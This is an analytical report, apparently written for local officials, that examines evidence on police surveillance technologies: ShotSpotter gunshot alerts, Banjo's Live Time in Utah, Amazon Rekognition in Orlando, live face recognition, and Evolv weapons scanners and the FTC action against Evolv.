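The precision of these alerts was therefore between 13 percent, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, and 95 percent, if all of them were. Critics and the vendor tend to choose opposite ends of that range. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, Brad Lander, then the New York City comptroller, said that false positives sent officers out "nearly 87 percent of the time", which treats every unconfirmed alert as false. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. The company is right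 that shooters can pick up their shell casings, so an unconfirmed alert may still have been gunfire, but an alert can't prove its own accuracy.

SoundThinking was answering a 2021 report by Chicago's Office of Inspector General, *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*. The report found that 41,830 of 50,176 alerts had a recorded outcome, and that officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. That is 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome. VerBruggen's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* reports that officers in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, found evidence of gunfire after 43 percent of alerts. Chicago counted only evidence of a gun crime, while Winston-Salem counted any distinct evidence of gunfire, and its officers may also have searched more thoroughly, so the gap doesn't show that the sensors worked four times better there.

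It is more useful to compare the alerts with 911 calls, because callers also mistake fireworks for gunfire. If officers confirmed only 13 percent of the shots that New York residents reported, the city's alerts would look no worse than its 911 calls. In Kansas City, Missouri, police were 15 percent more likely to classify a ShotSpotter alert as unfounded than a 911 call, according to a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. That disadvantage is real but much smaller than the New York percentages alone might suggest.

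Missed shootings are easier to study when a city has another record of them. During a year-long pilot in Durham, North Carolina, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of 52 serious incidents, while residents called 911 about 50 of them, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*. VerBruggen notes that detection rates in tests with staged gunfire ranged from 70 percent in St. Louis to more than 99 percent in Charleston.

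### What police gain from the alerts

Many alerts concern shots that nobody reports, so part of ShotSpotter's value is evidence that police would otherwise miss. In Chicago, the system produced more than 33,000 alerts in 2024 before the city switched it off that September. About three-quarters had no matching 911 call. According to VerBruggen's summary of police data, these unreported incidents accounted for roughly 100 of the 500 arrests that followed alerts and 100 of the 500 recovered guns, but only 8 of the 160 cases in which officers gave aid to a gunshot victim. These figures are more useful to a council than total arrests after alerts because they separate out the incidents that nobody called in.

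Alerts can also bring officers sooner. Public data for New York suggested an advantage of about five minutes, but the 911 calls in that comparison included robberies, burglaries and knife attacks. When the comptroller's auditors compared alerts only with calls about outdoor gunfire, the difference was 1 minute 38 seconds. The police replied that this comparison left out the time people take to call. Their objection has merit. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* reports that alerts in Kansas City arrived an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. Durham's median response time fell by 1.2 minutes. But in Detroit, researchers found no meaningful effect, according to a critical briefing from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026).

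Responding to alerts takes officers away from other work. One study of Chicago found that after ShotSpotter arrived, police took 13 percent longer to reach people who called 911 about other top-priority emergencies. In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project reported that response times in the areas ShotSpotter had covered improved by 4.2 minutes after the city switched it off. SoundThinking objected that response times had also improved by 2 minutes in areas that never had the system, and that the analysis compared a summer with a winter. Both objections are sensible, and a council could raise them when a vendor presents a fall in crime.

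The evidence on whether ShotSpotter saves lives is conflicting. The University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of police district boundaries and estimated in a newspaper article that the system saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago, with a roughly three-in-four chance that this was right. Eric Piza and colleagues used Chicago data from 2008 to 2019 and estimated that each of the 14 districts with the system had between 0.7 fewer and 2.5 more fatal shootings than expected. Even the most favourable figure in that range means only about ten fewer deaths across the city. The two studies cover different years, and the Crime Lab measured a victim's chance of survival while Piza's team counted fatal shootings. But these differences don't easily explain such a large gap, and Piza's peer-reviewed research deserves more weight than a newspaper article.

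Results on crime also vary by city. Dennis Mares and a colleague found 24 percent fewer assaults and homicides in the part of Winston-Salem that ShotSpotter covered, but Mares had earlier found no significant fall in violent crime in St. Louis. In 2025, researchers at Cleveland State University concluded that the system was accurate and sped up police responses in Cleveland but did not reduce crime, according to Government Technology's *Report Finds ShotSpotter Results Mixed for Cleveland Police*. SoundThinking presented the same study as evidence that faster responses were "ultimately saving lives".

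A study that finds no fall in shootings may be too small to detect one. The estimate for Kansas City ranged from 23 percent fewer fatal shootings to 30 percent more. VerBruggen, who is fairly favourable to the technology, argues that preventing a single homicide a year could justify the roughly $10 million that the largest cities pay. Yet his own figures suggest that spending the money on police officers would prevent more homicides. He puts the annual cost of an officer at $100,000 to $200,000 and cites an estimate that each additional officer prevents 0.1 homicides. At those rates, $10 million would pay for 50 to 100 officers, who would prevent 5 to 10 homicides.

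Fayetteville, North Carolina, asked outside researchers to evaluate its first 18 months with ShotSpotter. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) found that police responded faster to alerts than to 911 calls alone. Gunshot incidents had declined across the city, as they had nationally, but stayed fairly stable in the three areas with sensors. The city required officers to record what they found after every ShotSpotter alert, but the data it provided did not show what they found after 911 calls, so the researchers could not say whether alerts were more accurate than callers.

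## Demonstrated functions that were missing or could not run

Flock's cameras and ShotSpotter's microphones do roughly what their vendors show, though how well they do it is disputed. With some other products, the promised function was missing or would not run reliably for the buyer. In Utah, the company Banjo sold officials software that it said could detect crimes automatically, but the state auditor later found only a dashboard. In Orlando, Florida, Amazon supplied face recognition software that police elsewhere were already using, but the city could never run it reliably on its own cameras. Both cases ended years ago, but they are unusually well documented because journalists obtained contracts and emails, and Utah's auditor reviewed Banjo's product.

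### Banjo's presentation in Lehi

On December 3, 2019, a work session of the Lehi, Utah, city council began with a presentation on police software, according to Lehi Free Press' *Council hints at new parks bond for baseball complex and more* (2019). Police chief Darren Paul introduced the company, Banjo, and its lobbyist, Bryan Smith, described its product, Live Time. Smith said the software combined traffic cameras, social media posts and other public and private data on a single map, so police could spot an emergency as it happened. Lehi would pay nothing, because Banjo had state funding.

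Smith gave the example of a 2018 drill in which the state attorney general's office staged a child abduction with police and invited Banjo to take part. In Vice's *This Small Company Is Turning Utah Into a Surveillance Panopticon* (2020), Smith says police with a "staff of 100" took eight hours to recover the simulated child. He says Banjo located the child in 27 seconds, "and we could have helped them recover the ...".

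These times measure different things. The eight hours ended with the child's recovery, while the 27 seconds ended when Banjo had a location. The four minutes were Smith's estimate of a recovery that never took place. A fair comparison would set the 27 seconds against the time police needed to locate the child, and would include what police and Banjo each knew at the start. Smith showed a slide listing the software's many data sources, from 911 calls to air quality, but didn't explain how it had found the child.

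Accounts of the drill also differ. The state auditor, John Dougall, recalled Banjo telling the state that Live Time had found the child in eight minutes, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *State auditors find that Banjo oversold its surveillance tech*. Eight minutes would still be remarkable, but it is almost 18 times as long as 27 seconds. The two figures may describe different stages of the exercise, but a council can't judge a test without knowing when timing started and stopped.

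Smith also told members that Banjo had detected the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas within seconds by combining social media posts with camera footage of people running across a road. But he acknowledged that the company was not working with law enforcement at the time. No police department had received an alert, so none could confirm when the software raised one or how often it raised similar alerts on nights when nothing happened. Las Vegas police told Vice that they had never had a formal conversation with Banjo.

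A week after the presentation, the council adopted a resolution to work with the company. Lehi agreed to share its public safety cameras, the locations of city vehicles, its emergency dispatch system and police records with personal details removed. The city signed the contract at the end of January 2020.

The same week, the reporter Jason Koebler asked Lehi's police for any presentations, contracts or case reports concerning Banjo. According to the correspondence in *Banjo Utah (Lehi City Police Department)* (Koebler, 2020), the department first replied that it had none, but the city recorder later found some documents. The recorder may simply have kept the city's files, but the police, who had introduced the product to the council, apparently held no written claims to check it against.

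Lehi's council had some reasons to be confident, since the software was free, the police chief had introduced it, and the state had already chosen it. In Springville, another Utah city, a Banjo representative told officials in January that about 70 other cities and counties had agreed to share data. KSL's *Utah police look to artificial intelligence for assistance* reports that Springville's council heard the presentation but did not decide immediately. A long list of participants is weak evidence if each joined for the same reasons as Lehi. Banjo also told agencies that Live Time would work better with more data, which gave cities a reason to join before the software had produced any results.

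### How the state bought Live Time

Lehi was a minor participant. The main buyer was the state, through the office of Attorney General Sean Reyes. The office first hired Banjo without a competitive process, under a contract that took effect in November 2018. The Democratic Attorneys General Association's *ICYMI* (2020) quotes a newspaper investigation that put this contract at $750,000 and found emails about bypassing the normal process. *ICYMI* is a campaign page published when Reyes, a Republican, was seeking re-election.

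Utah then held a competition. Officials from the attorney general's office and the state's technology, transportation and public safety departments evaluated the proposals, and Banjo won in June 2019. The contract was worth about $20.7 million over five years. It covered all 29 counties and the state's 13 largest cities, so the choice of Banjo affected many councils that had taken no part in it.

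The contract promised "live artificial intelligence" that could analyse and validate thousands of data sources at once, according to Deseret News. In August 2019, Smith told emergency officials that there were not enough people to watch all the cameras. Utah's transportation department had more than a thousand, and Banjo installed its own servers at the department's headquarters to collect their video. A person with a good map can search a few cameras near a reported crime, but watching all of them for unreported crimes requires software. This function made Live Time worth more than an ordinary dashboard.

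The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) notes that Reyes' representatives said Live Time could help solve crimes in seconds or minutes, but they could never name a case in which it had done so. When Vice asked Reyes' chief of staff, Ric Cantrell, for an example in March 2020, he said, "I'm waiting for case studies from Banjo." The Utah Highway Patrol found no case reports that involved the software, and police departments that had signed up said they had not used it.

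Cantrell's partial explanation was that Utah had not had a major kidnapping in two years. But Banjo also advertised that it could detect fires, traffic accidents and cars driving the wrong way. Accidents happen every day in a state of three million people, so the highway patrol could have compared Live Time's alerts with its own crash records within a few weeks.

The state stopped the project for a different reason. In April 2020, reporters revealed that Banjo's founder, Damien Patton, had once belonged to a white supremacist group and taken part in a drive-by shooting at a synagogue when he was 17. KSL's *Utah halts crime-detection deal over company's past KKK ties* reports that Reyes suspended the contract and asked for an independent audit to address privacy concerns and possible bias. Without the scandal, officials might have taken much longer to discover what the software lacked.

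### What the auditor found

Dougall convened a commission of experts, and Banjo demonstrated Live Time to them on June 12, 2020. The commission compared the demonstration with Banjo's written proposal from the competition. The Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021) describes several discrepancies. It also cites the council's video of Smith's presentation in Lehi as an example of Banjo's earlier claims.

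| Banjo's earlier claim | What the commission saw or heard |
|---|---|
| Live detection of abductions, shootings and traffic accidents | A dashboard of data from 911 centres, police and state traffic cameras |
| Use of social media and private security data | Banjo mentioned an agreement with Twitter, but there was no sign of Twitter data in the product |
| Artificial intelligence | Banjo said its techniques did not meet the industry definition |

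Banjo's statement about artificial intelligence is strong evidence because it contradicted the company's own sales material. But by then officials feared that Live Time might discriminate, which gave Banjo a reason to make it sound simple. Dougall told the Tribune that the product was not sophisticated enough for the kind of bias that comes from machine learning. The findings about the missing Twitter data and the limited range of sources don't depend on how anyone defines artificial intelligence.

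The auditor found that the attorney general's office had never validated the result of the abduction drill and had accepted Banjo's account. A skilled operator might have found the child using the dashboard, so the 27-second time, even if accurate, is almost useless as a prediction. A city would need to know whether an ordinary dispatcher could repeat the search, and the drill could show that only if an observer had recorded which steps the software performed.

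The competition didn't correct the error because the evaluators scored vendors' claims rather than what their products could do. Suppose one company accurately describes a good dashboard and offers it for $5 million, while another promises automatic detection for $20 million. If nobody tests either product, the second company may win on quality and then deliver an equivalent dashboard. The auditor concluded that other vendors might have met the lower standard that Live Time reached, but the state never considered them against that standard.

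Cities and emergency centres also took risks to get the promised function. Some 911 centres let Banjo query their databases directly, through a connection whose security keys the company controlled. The auditor considered this a serious breach of good practice, since a badly configured database could have exposed personal information. The auditor also found that the product's limited abilities made misuse of such information much less likely than people had feared.

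Live Time no longer contained any Utah data when the auditor's staff examined it, so they couldn't watch it handle a real emergency or reconstruct the drill. They could establish that the product shown in June 2020 fell short of the proposal, but not exactly what Banjo's staff had used in 2018.

### The attorney general's reply

Reyes thanked the auditor and welcomed the finding that sensitive personal information had not gone to Banjo, which the auditor had stated more cautiously. In a letter, the Utah Attorney General's Office (2021) argued that the review had examined an unfinished product. Banjo had supplied some preliminary dashboards but was still building and testing the system when the state suspended the contract. Both sides had expected to connect more data before the system reached its full capabilities. In a later statement, the office said that the system, "had it been fully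 built out, would have saved lives".

Cantrell had told the Associated Press in 2020, before the audit, that work on the system was continuing, according to the Daily Herald. Governments can reasonably pay a company to develop something new if the contract describes the work as development and ties payments to working parts. By the time of the audit, the state had paid Banjo more than $3.3 million, and the University of Utah and the city of Ogden had together paid another $636,000.

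But the defence conflicts with the sales presentation. Smith described the drill to Lehi's council as something Live Time had already done in 2018. If the software still lacked its main function in 2020, the attorney general's office needed to explain how the software had found the child two years earlier, but the office's reply did not mention the drill. The office did say it would encourage agencies to use the procurement principles that the auditor's commission had written, which include validating a vendor's claims.

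### Amazon's demonstration and Orlando's cameras

At a developer conference in Seoul in May 2018, Ranju Das, who led Amazon's Rekognition software, called Orlando "a launch partner of ours" with "cameras all over the city", according to WHYY's *Orlando Police testing Amazon’s real-time facial recognition*. He said Amazon analysed the cameras' video in real time and searched it against a collection of faces. He showed the software recognising people in footage that he said came from an Orlando traffic camera. The city could get an alert when a "person of interest" appeared, or reconstruct where that person had been.

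Orlando had about 180 security cameras, but Rekognition was connected to only eight of them. Four were at police headquarters, three were downtown and one was at a recreation centre. The software compared faces with those of seven police officers who had volunteered for a test. The city had been trying the software in a free pilot since December 2017 and was not using it in investigations.

Amazon corrected Das after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drew attention to the project. KPBS's *Orlando Police End Test Of Amazon's Real-Time Facial 'Rekognition' System* reports that, according to the company, Orlando had not installed cameras all over the city and was not using the software "in production". Das apologised to the city's police by email and wrote that he "misspoke", according to records described in BuzzFeed News' *With No Laws To Guide It, Here's How Orlando Is Using Amazon's*.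 Das was speaking to developers, so the talk is not evidence of how Amazon presented the product to Orlando. But any official elsewhere who watched the video would have thought an American city was already using live face search.

To produce the footage Das showed, Amazon only had to process a few minutes of video from one suitable camera. In Orlando, cameras had to send video continuously to Amazon's servers, where the software would detect faces, compare them with the officers' photographs, and email the police if it found a match. If any of these steps failed, the police would get no alert, however good the face matching was.

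In February 2018 a team from Amazon spent two days connecting the cameras. One of its employees then emailed the police that "the full loop is working", with some correct matches and some missed faces. But the city's chief information officer, Rosa Akhtarkhavari, told Orlando Weekly that summer that staff had not yet seen the alerts work. One of the three camera types was very old, and its stream kept stopping.

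The second phase of the pilot went no better. "We have not, today, established a reliable stream," Akhtarkhavari said during that phase, in an interview that Orlando Weekly published when the pilot ended. She also said the city had never got as far as testing images. Her statements are hard to reconcile with Amazon's email from February 2018. Most likely, the software ran briefly while Amazon's engineers were there, but never long enough for the city to test it properly. If so, an official who visited on the right day could have seen a successful demonstration of a system that Orlando could not use.

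### Why the system would not run

Bandwidth was the main obstacle. Live video uses network capacity for as long as the camera is on, and Orlando couldn't run the software with more than one camera at a time. If each camera sent 4 megabits a second, eight cameras would need 32 megabits a second and all 180 would need 720, continuously and on top of the city's other traffic. Because of the cost, Akhtarkhavari had never planned to stream every camera at once. But the pilot failed with only eight cameras, far fewer than in the system Das had described.

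A person who helped install Rekognition, and who requested anonymity because of a confidentiality agreement, told Orlando Weekly that the cameras lacked the resolution to show the officers clearly. The cameras were also about ten feet above the ground, so they often recorded only the tops of people's heads.

The cameras' height made low resolution a bigger problem. A camera ten feet up looks down at an angle of about 42 degrees at someone five feet away whose face is 5.5 feet above the ground. At 25 feet the angle is only about 10 degrees, which gives a much better view of the face, but the face is only about a quarter as wide in the picture. A low-resolution camera may not record enough detail to identify it. Orlando had bought its cameras for people to watch the street, and a person can follow someone in a red coat without seeing their face.

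Amazon offered to supply its own cameras, but the city declined. New cameras might have solved the problem with the pictures, but they would still have needed bandwidth. Orlando wanted to know whether the software would work with the equipment it already owned. A successful pilot on Amazon's cameras would not have tested that, and it would have left out the cost of replacing the city's own cameras.

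City officials had some warning from a 2017 test, in which researchers at the University of Central Florida used ten of Orlando's cameras to try out software meant to recognise people's actions. That test also had bandwidth problems and ended after a year with little progress, mainly because the city lacked staff who could maintain such a system. In its final memo on Rekognition, Orlando again said it had been unable to commit enough resources. Route Fifty's *The Hidden Challenges in Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) treats the pilot as a sign that money and staffing could limit police use of the technology as much as bans do.

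### How to read Orlando's result

Orlando's pilot ended in July 2019, after two phases that lasted 15 months in total. When the city announced the second phase, it said it wanted to find out whether Amazon's software could "reliably identify specific individuals", according to a statement quoted by Privacy SOS. It never found out, because it couldn't supply the software with usable video for long enough. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, went further than the evidence when he said the city had finally learned that Amazon's technology "doesn't work".

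The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was already using Rekognition for a simpler job. Deputies uploaded a photograph of an unidentified suspect and searched about 300,000 booking photographs, which cost the office $6 to $12 a month. They didn't need a live stream and could choose the clearest frame from a shop's video. The software could return results in seconds, but this was not evidence that Orlando's street cameras could support live searches.

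Orlando officials confused these two uses in a July 2018 memo supporting the second phase. They cited the success of face recognition after the Capital Gazette newspaper shooting in Annapolis, Maryland. Police there had photographed a man already in custody and compared the picture with a database. "It's different," a spokesperson for the Maryland police told Orlando Weekly when asked about Orlando's plan.

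The police chief, John Mina, said in 2018, "We don't even know if the product works." Yet he had endorsed the programme in a statement on Amazon's website that May. Another city's chief might reasonably have read the statement as a recommendation from a satisfied customer. Asking Mina whether his department had ever received an alert would have corrected that impression.

Amazon's conduct was mixed. Its sales staff warned Orlando early on that the trial "may generate as many questions as answers", which was accurate and more modest than Das's talk. The company also waived $52,800 in charges over the two phases and repeatedly sent employees to help. When the pilot ended, Amazon said police should have access to "the best technology" and cited its advice that they consider only matches with at least 99 percent confidence.

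That advice was a response to a different criticism. In July 2018 the ACLU had used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members at its default confidence setting of 80 percent. Amazon objected that police should use a much higher threshold. But a higher threshold also misses more people, and because Orlando's cameras recorded the tops of people's heads, a 99 percent threshold would probably have produced very few alerts there.

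The pilot had problems, but it was fairly cheap and did not commit Orlando to a long contract. The city learned that it would need better cameras, more bandwidth and more staff before it could test the software's accuracy. Utah, by contrast, paid millions of dollars before anyone outside the project carefully compared Live Time with its description.

### Live face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Police can now run live face recognition on city streets, so Orlando's failure does not show that the technology is unworkable. London's Metropolitan Police has reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced about 2,000 alerts, ten of which it counted as false. By that count, more than 99 percent of the alerts were correct. At a football final in Cardiff in 2017, a police system flagged 2,470 people and was wrong about 2,297 of them, so only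 about 7 percent of its alerts were correct.

The improvement comes partly from better software and partly from better conditions. London's police usually use vans with cameras chosen for the task and park where people will walk towards the cameras, which avoids the awkward angles and ageing equipment that Orlando had to work with. The force's figures provide little evidence of the system's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many wanted people passed the cameras without triggering an alert. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase the number of these vans from 10 to 50.

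Fixed cameras can also support live face recognition. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had for two years received live alerts on their phones from a private network with more than 200 face recognition cameras. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief had paused the alerts that April over doubts that they complied with a city ordinance. This is close to what Das described in Seoul, although the arrests don't show how often the system was wrong. A vendor who demonstrates live face search in 2026 is probably showing a function that exists, but a city with old cameras and a slow network could still have Orlando's problems.

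### The question that would have exposed each gap

Lehi's council could have asked Smith to show them an alert that Live Time had raised by itself about a real event in Utah. Asking required no technical knowledge, and an alert about a local crash would have been enough. The answer would have helped members tell automatic detection from a search by a skilled operator, which the abduction drill did not. Three months later, neither Banjo nor the attorney general's office could give Vice a single real case. If Smith had replied that the system was still under construction, members would have learned that they were sharing the city's data with an unfinished product. The question would have been even more useful in the spring of 2019, before the state chose Banjo.

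Orlando needed to know how many of its existing cameras could send the software clear, continuous video at the same time. Amazon couldn't have determined this alone, because it depended on the city's network and on where the cameras were mounted. Before anyone installed face recognition, a technician could have found out by streaming from all eight cameras for a week and checking whether the officers' faces were visible. More than a year into the project, at most one camera could send usable video, and even that one didn't always work.

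## Weapons scanners whose accuracy fell short in daily use

Orlando's pilot ended before anyone could measure its software's accuracy. Walk-through weapons scanners are much easier to get running, and some buyers have counted their errors over thousands of visits. The best-documented scanner is Express, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv. New York City tried it in a hospital and in the subway, and the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), later sued Evolv over its advertising. This evidence covers only Evolv, and other companies' scanners may perform better or worse.

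### How the scanner tells a gun from a set of keys

Evolv's *Health & Safety* (2024) describes the method. The scanner emits radio waves of extremely low frequency as a person walks through. Their changing magnetic field magnetises steel and drives small currents through metal objects, which then produce weak fields of their own. From these, software calculates each object's magnetic polarizability tensor, which is M in this equation:

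m = M × H

H is the field the scanner applies, and m is the strength and direction of the object's magnetic response. M is a three-by-three table of numbers, because an object can respond differently in each direction. A steel gun barrel, for example, responds more strongly along its length than across it. The software uses M to estimate features related to the object's volume, shape and type of metal. A classifier trained on guns, metal bombs, keys, phones and laptops then classifies those features as more like those of a threat or a harmless item.

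Some harmless items contain enough metal to resemble a weapon. In a 2026 sales brief, Evolv acknowledges that bags packed with laptops and umbrellas can cause more alerts, and that a system tuned to ignore such items "may also miss certain types of weapons". Customers choose a sensitivity level from A to G, and the brief shows how that choice affects the share of people who set off an alert at one school.

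| Sensitivity level | Express alone | Express, with bags sent through a separate X-ray machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| D | 5% | 1% (estimate) |
| E | 27% (estimate) | 2% |
| F | 43% (estimate) | 6% |
| G | 60% (estimate) | 16% (estimate) |

Students had to pass their laptops around the scanner to keep alerts to 5 percent at level D. The X-ray machine let the school use higher levels, but the last column leaves out the alerts that the X-ray machine raised. The school had also upgraded to a newer version of Express, so the bags may not explain the whole improvement.

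By these estimates, moving up one level from D would raise the share of people who trigger an alert from one in 20 to more than one in four, and at level G most students would set off the alarm on an ordinary morning. Buyers would not see this in a demonstration where a salesperson walks through alone with a gun.

### The hospital trial and the mayor's demonstration

New York tested Express for seven months in 2022 at Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx. The local news site Hell Gate obtained the results through a records request. According to its article *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024), visitors and staff walked through a scanner 194,000 times and set off an alarm about 26 percent of the time.

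| What staff found after the alarm | Alarms | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing dangerous | about 43,800 | 85.7% |
| A law enforcement officer, presumably armed | 7,027 | 13.7% |
| A gun, knife or other possible weapon on anyone else | 295 | 0.6% |

Critics often cite the fact that 85 percent of the alarms were false. The scanners falsely flagged about 23 percent of harmless people. Police officers set off nearly all the correct alarms, and for each possible weapon found on someone else, staff dealt with about 148 false alarms.

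The scanners found 24 guns and 139 knives, which a hospital might consider worth the trouble. Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the scanners, called these finds "essentially a coincidence". A machine that flagged a quarter of visitors at random would find about a quarter of the weapons. Nobody can tell whether Express did better without knowing how many weapons it missed. The hospital could have roughly estimated this by counting the armed officers who walked through without an alarm.

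Mayor Eric Adams presented the scanner to reporters at the Fulton Street subway station on March 28, 2024. *Reeling from subway shootings, NYC launches metal detectors* (Matthews, 2024) reports that the scanner beeped after a brief delay when an officer with a holstered gun walked through, and stayed silent for officers carrying phones and other electronics. This was a better demonstration than one with only a gun, but it involved very few people. Even at Jacobi's false alarm rate, three unarmed officers would all pass without an alarm about 45 percent of the time.

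"What we witnessed, it's living up to our expectations," Adams said. He promised the city would do its own analysis and said he was hearing good reports from city hospitals, but he did not mention the Jacobi results. Police refused to release data from another 2022 trial, at City Hall, saying it would reveal their techniques.

Weeks earlier, Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, had told investors that subways were "not a place that we think is a good use-case". City officials could have asked him why before they planned a pilot there. A City Hall spokesperson later told Hell Gate that the announcement "was never about one specific company", although Adams had named Evolv as the city's partner.

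### The subway pilot

Police tested the scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days that summer. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Police put the false alarm rate at 4.29 percent of all scans.

In 12 of the 130 alerts, or about 9 percent, the passenger was carrying a knife. Police would not say whether these were illegal blades or pocket knives that passengers are allowed to carry, so the share of alerts that involved a prohibited weapon could be anywhere from zero to 9 percent.

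The false alarm rate in the subway trial was less than a fifth of the rate at Jacobi. The published results don't include the sensitivity level for either trial, but at the school in Evolv's brief, changing the sensitivity by one level made about as large a difference. Hospital visitors and subway passengers may also carry different things.

Even the lower rate causes trouble when few people are armed. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 carries a gun and the scanner detects 90 percent of guns. Both figures are assumptions, since the pilot measured neither. With a false alarm rate of 4.3 percent, the precision is:

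precision = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alarms)

= (1 × 0.9) ÷ (1 × 0.9 + 9,999 × 0.043)

= 0.9 ÷ 430.9, or about 0.2 percent

Police screening 10,000 passengers would expect about 430 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about one alert in 480 would find a gun. A scanner that never missed a gun would still produce 430 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would reduce them to 100.

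Each alert takes an officer's time and delays a passenger. EFF also warns that officers who expect an armed person may injure or kill someone who is unarmed. At the pilot's rate, screening all of the subway's roughly 3 million daily riders would cause about 129,000 false alarms a day. Schwarz had predicted a million, using Jacobi's alarm rate and a higher estimate of ridership. Neither estimate applies to the city's actual plan, which was to put scanners in only some stations.

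The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the pilot "objectively a failure". Finding no guns is weak evidence for that view. People do carry guns in the subway, where police had seized 17 that year by late March. But if one passenger in 10,000 had a gun, even a perfect scanner would find none in a group of 2,749 about 76 percent of the time.

The mayor's office said instead that the scanners had deterred people from bringing guns. Police added that there had been no shootings at the pilot stations, according to amNewYork's *AI-powered subway weapons scanners found no guns during summer pilot program*. But the whole subway system had only five killings in 2023, so a month without a shooting at 20 stations would be likely with or without scanners. To find evidence of deterrence, the city would have to compare these stations with similar ones over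 a much longer period and check whether armed passengers had used another entrance.

The published pilot results also don't show how many weapons the scanners missed. Police could have learned this by searching some passengers who set off no alarm, or by sending testers through with hidden weapons. Their four-sentence statement included no results from such tests. It also left out how long each screening took, how many officers each scanner needed and how many riders refused, so the public could not weigh the 12 knives found against the police time used and the burden on riders.

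The city paid Evolv nothing for the pilot and had not signed a contract when it released the results that October. By then, the city's Department of Investigation was looking into how the Adams administration came to work with the company.

### The edited test report

A buyer who wanted outside evidence about Express could read a public report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4 tested the scanner in 2021 and published an average score of 2.84 out of 3. It also produced a private version of the report with much less favourable details. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, obtained the private version and shared it with the BBC.

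BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that Express missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs, and that the private report scored it 1.3 out of 3 in that category. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 63 percent. IPVM reports that some knives never set off an alarm and that the scanner caught 92 percent of very small pistols. It detected many other types of gun every time.

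Readers could not see these differences in the public score because it was an average. NCS4 combined eight assessments of metal detection, including the one for knives, into a single score of 2.7. The overall average also included full marks for features such as a red icon that appears when a tablet loses its connection. NCS4 did not test laptops, drinks tumblers or umbrellas. A draft included a warning that these "will produce false alerts", but after Evolv's vice president of technical sales edited the draft, the published version had "may" instead of "will".

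Drafts also show an Evolv employee deleting the 1.3 score and a sentence saying the system did not consistently detect knives. NCS4 said Evolv had used "track changes" only to give feedback, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. Evolv said it had never asked for a change to a score. Whoever decided on the changes, the public version left out the unfavourable results.

Evolv defended the omission by arguing that publishing weaknesses would give attackers a "blueprint". This is a reasonable concern about revealing which knives the scanner misses. Customers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but council members who signed one might be unable to discuss the results at a public meeting. The argument is also weaker for false alarms, since knowing how often laptops set off the scanner does little to help someone smuggle in a gun.

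Evolv had advertised the report as validation by a "fully independent third party", but NCS4 told IPVM that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". The FTC later alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the test and remove negative information, or that it sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). The commissioner is not the law professor of the same name.

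Evolv also backed away from a claim that the British government had tested its scanner. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv told the BBC it had changed the wording to "better reflect the process taken".

### The Federal Trade Commission's complaint and order

In November 2024, the FTC filed a complaint alleging, according to its announcement, that Evolv had falsely claimed its Express scanner would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The FTC also challenged Evolv's claims that the scanner was faster and more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70 percent.

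One of the FTC's examples was an October 2022 stabbing at a high school in Utica, New York, where the scanners failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student had brought in. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the school system's scanners cost $3.7 million. After the stabbing, officials raised the sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50 percent, according to Gizmodo. At that rate, staff at a school of 1,000 unarmed students would have to check 500 of them each morning, which would eliminate much of the promised saving in labour.

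The FTC's complaint, as quoted by EFF, also calls the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction". Express detects only metal, but its software evidently filters out a lot of it, because most subway passengers probably carry a phone or keys, and about 95 percent of the pilot's scans raised no alert. Staff can also keep a traditional metal detector from alerting on phones by turning down its sensitivity, but it may then miss small weapons. A buyer would have to test both devices on the same people and weapons to find out whether Express justifies its price, which EFF puts at five times that of a metal detector.

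Evolv had begun to soften its advertising before the complaint. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, found that the company promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" two months later and "safer zones" by November 2023. Evolv said it regretted any past statements that had confused people.

Evolv settled, and a court entered the agreed order on December 5, 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it has reliable evidence for them. Evolv may still advertise any figure it can support, although EFF described the order as a ban on making such claims at all.

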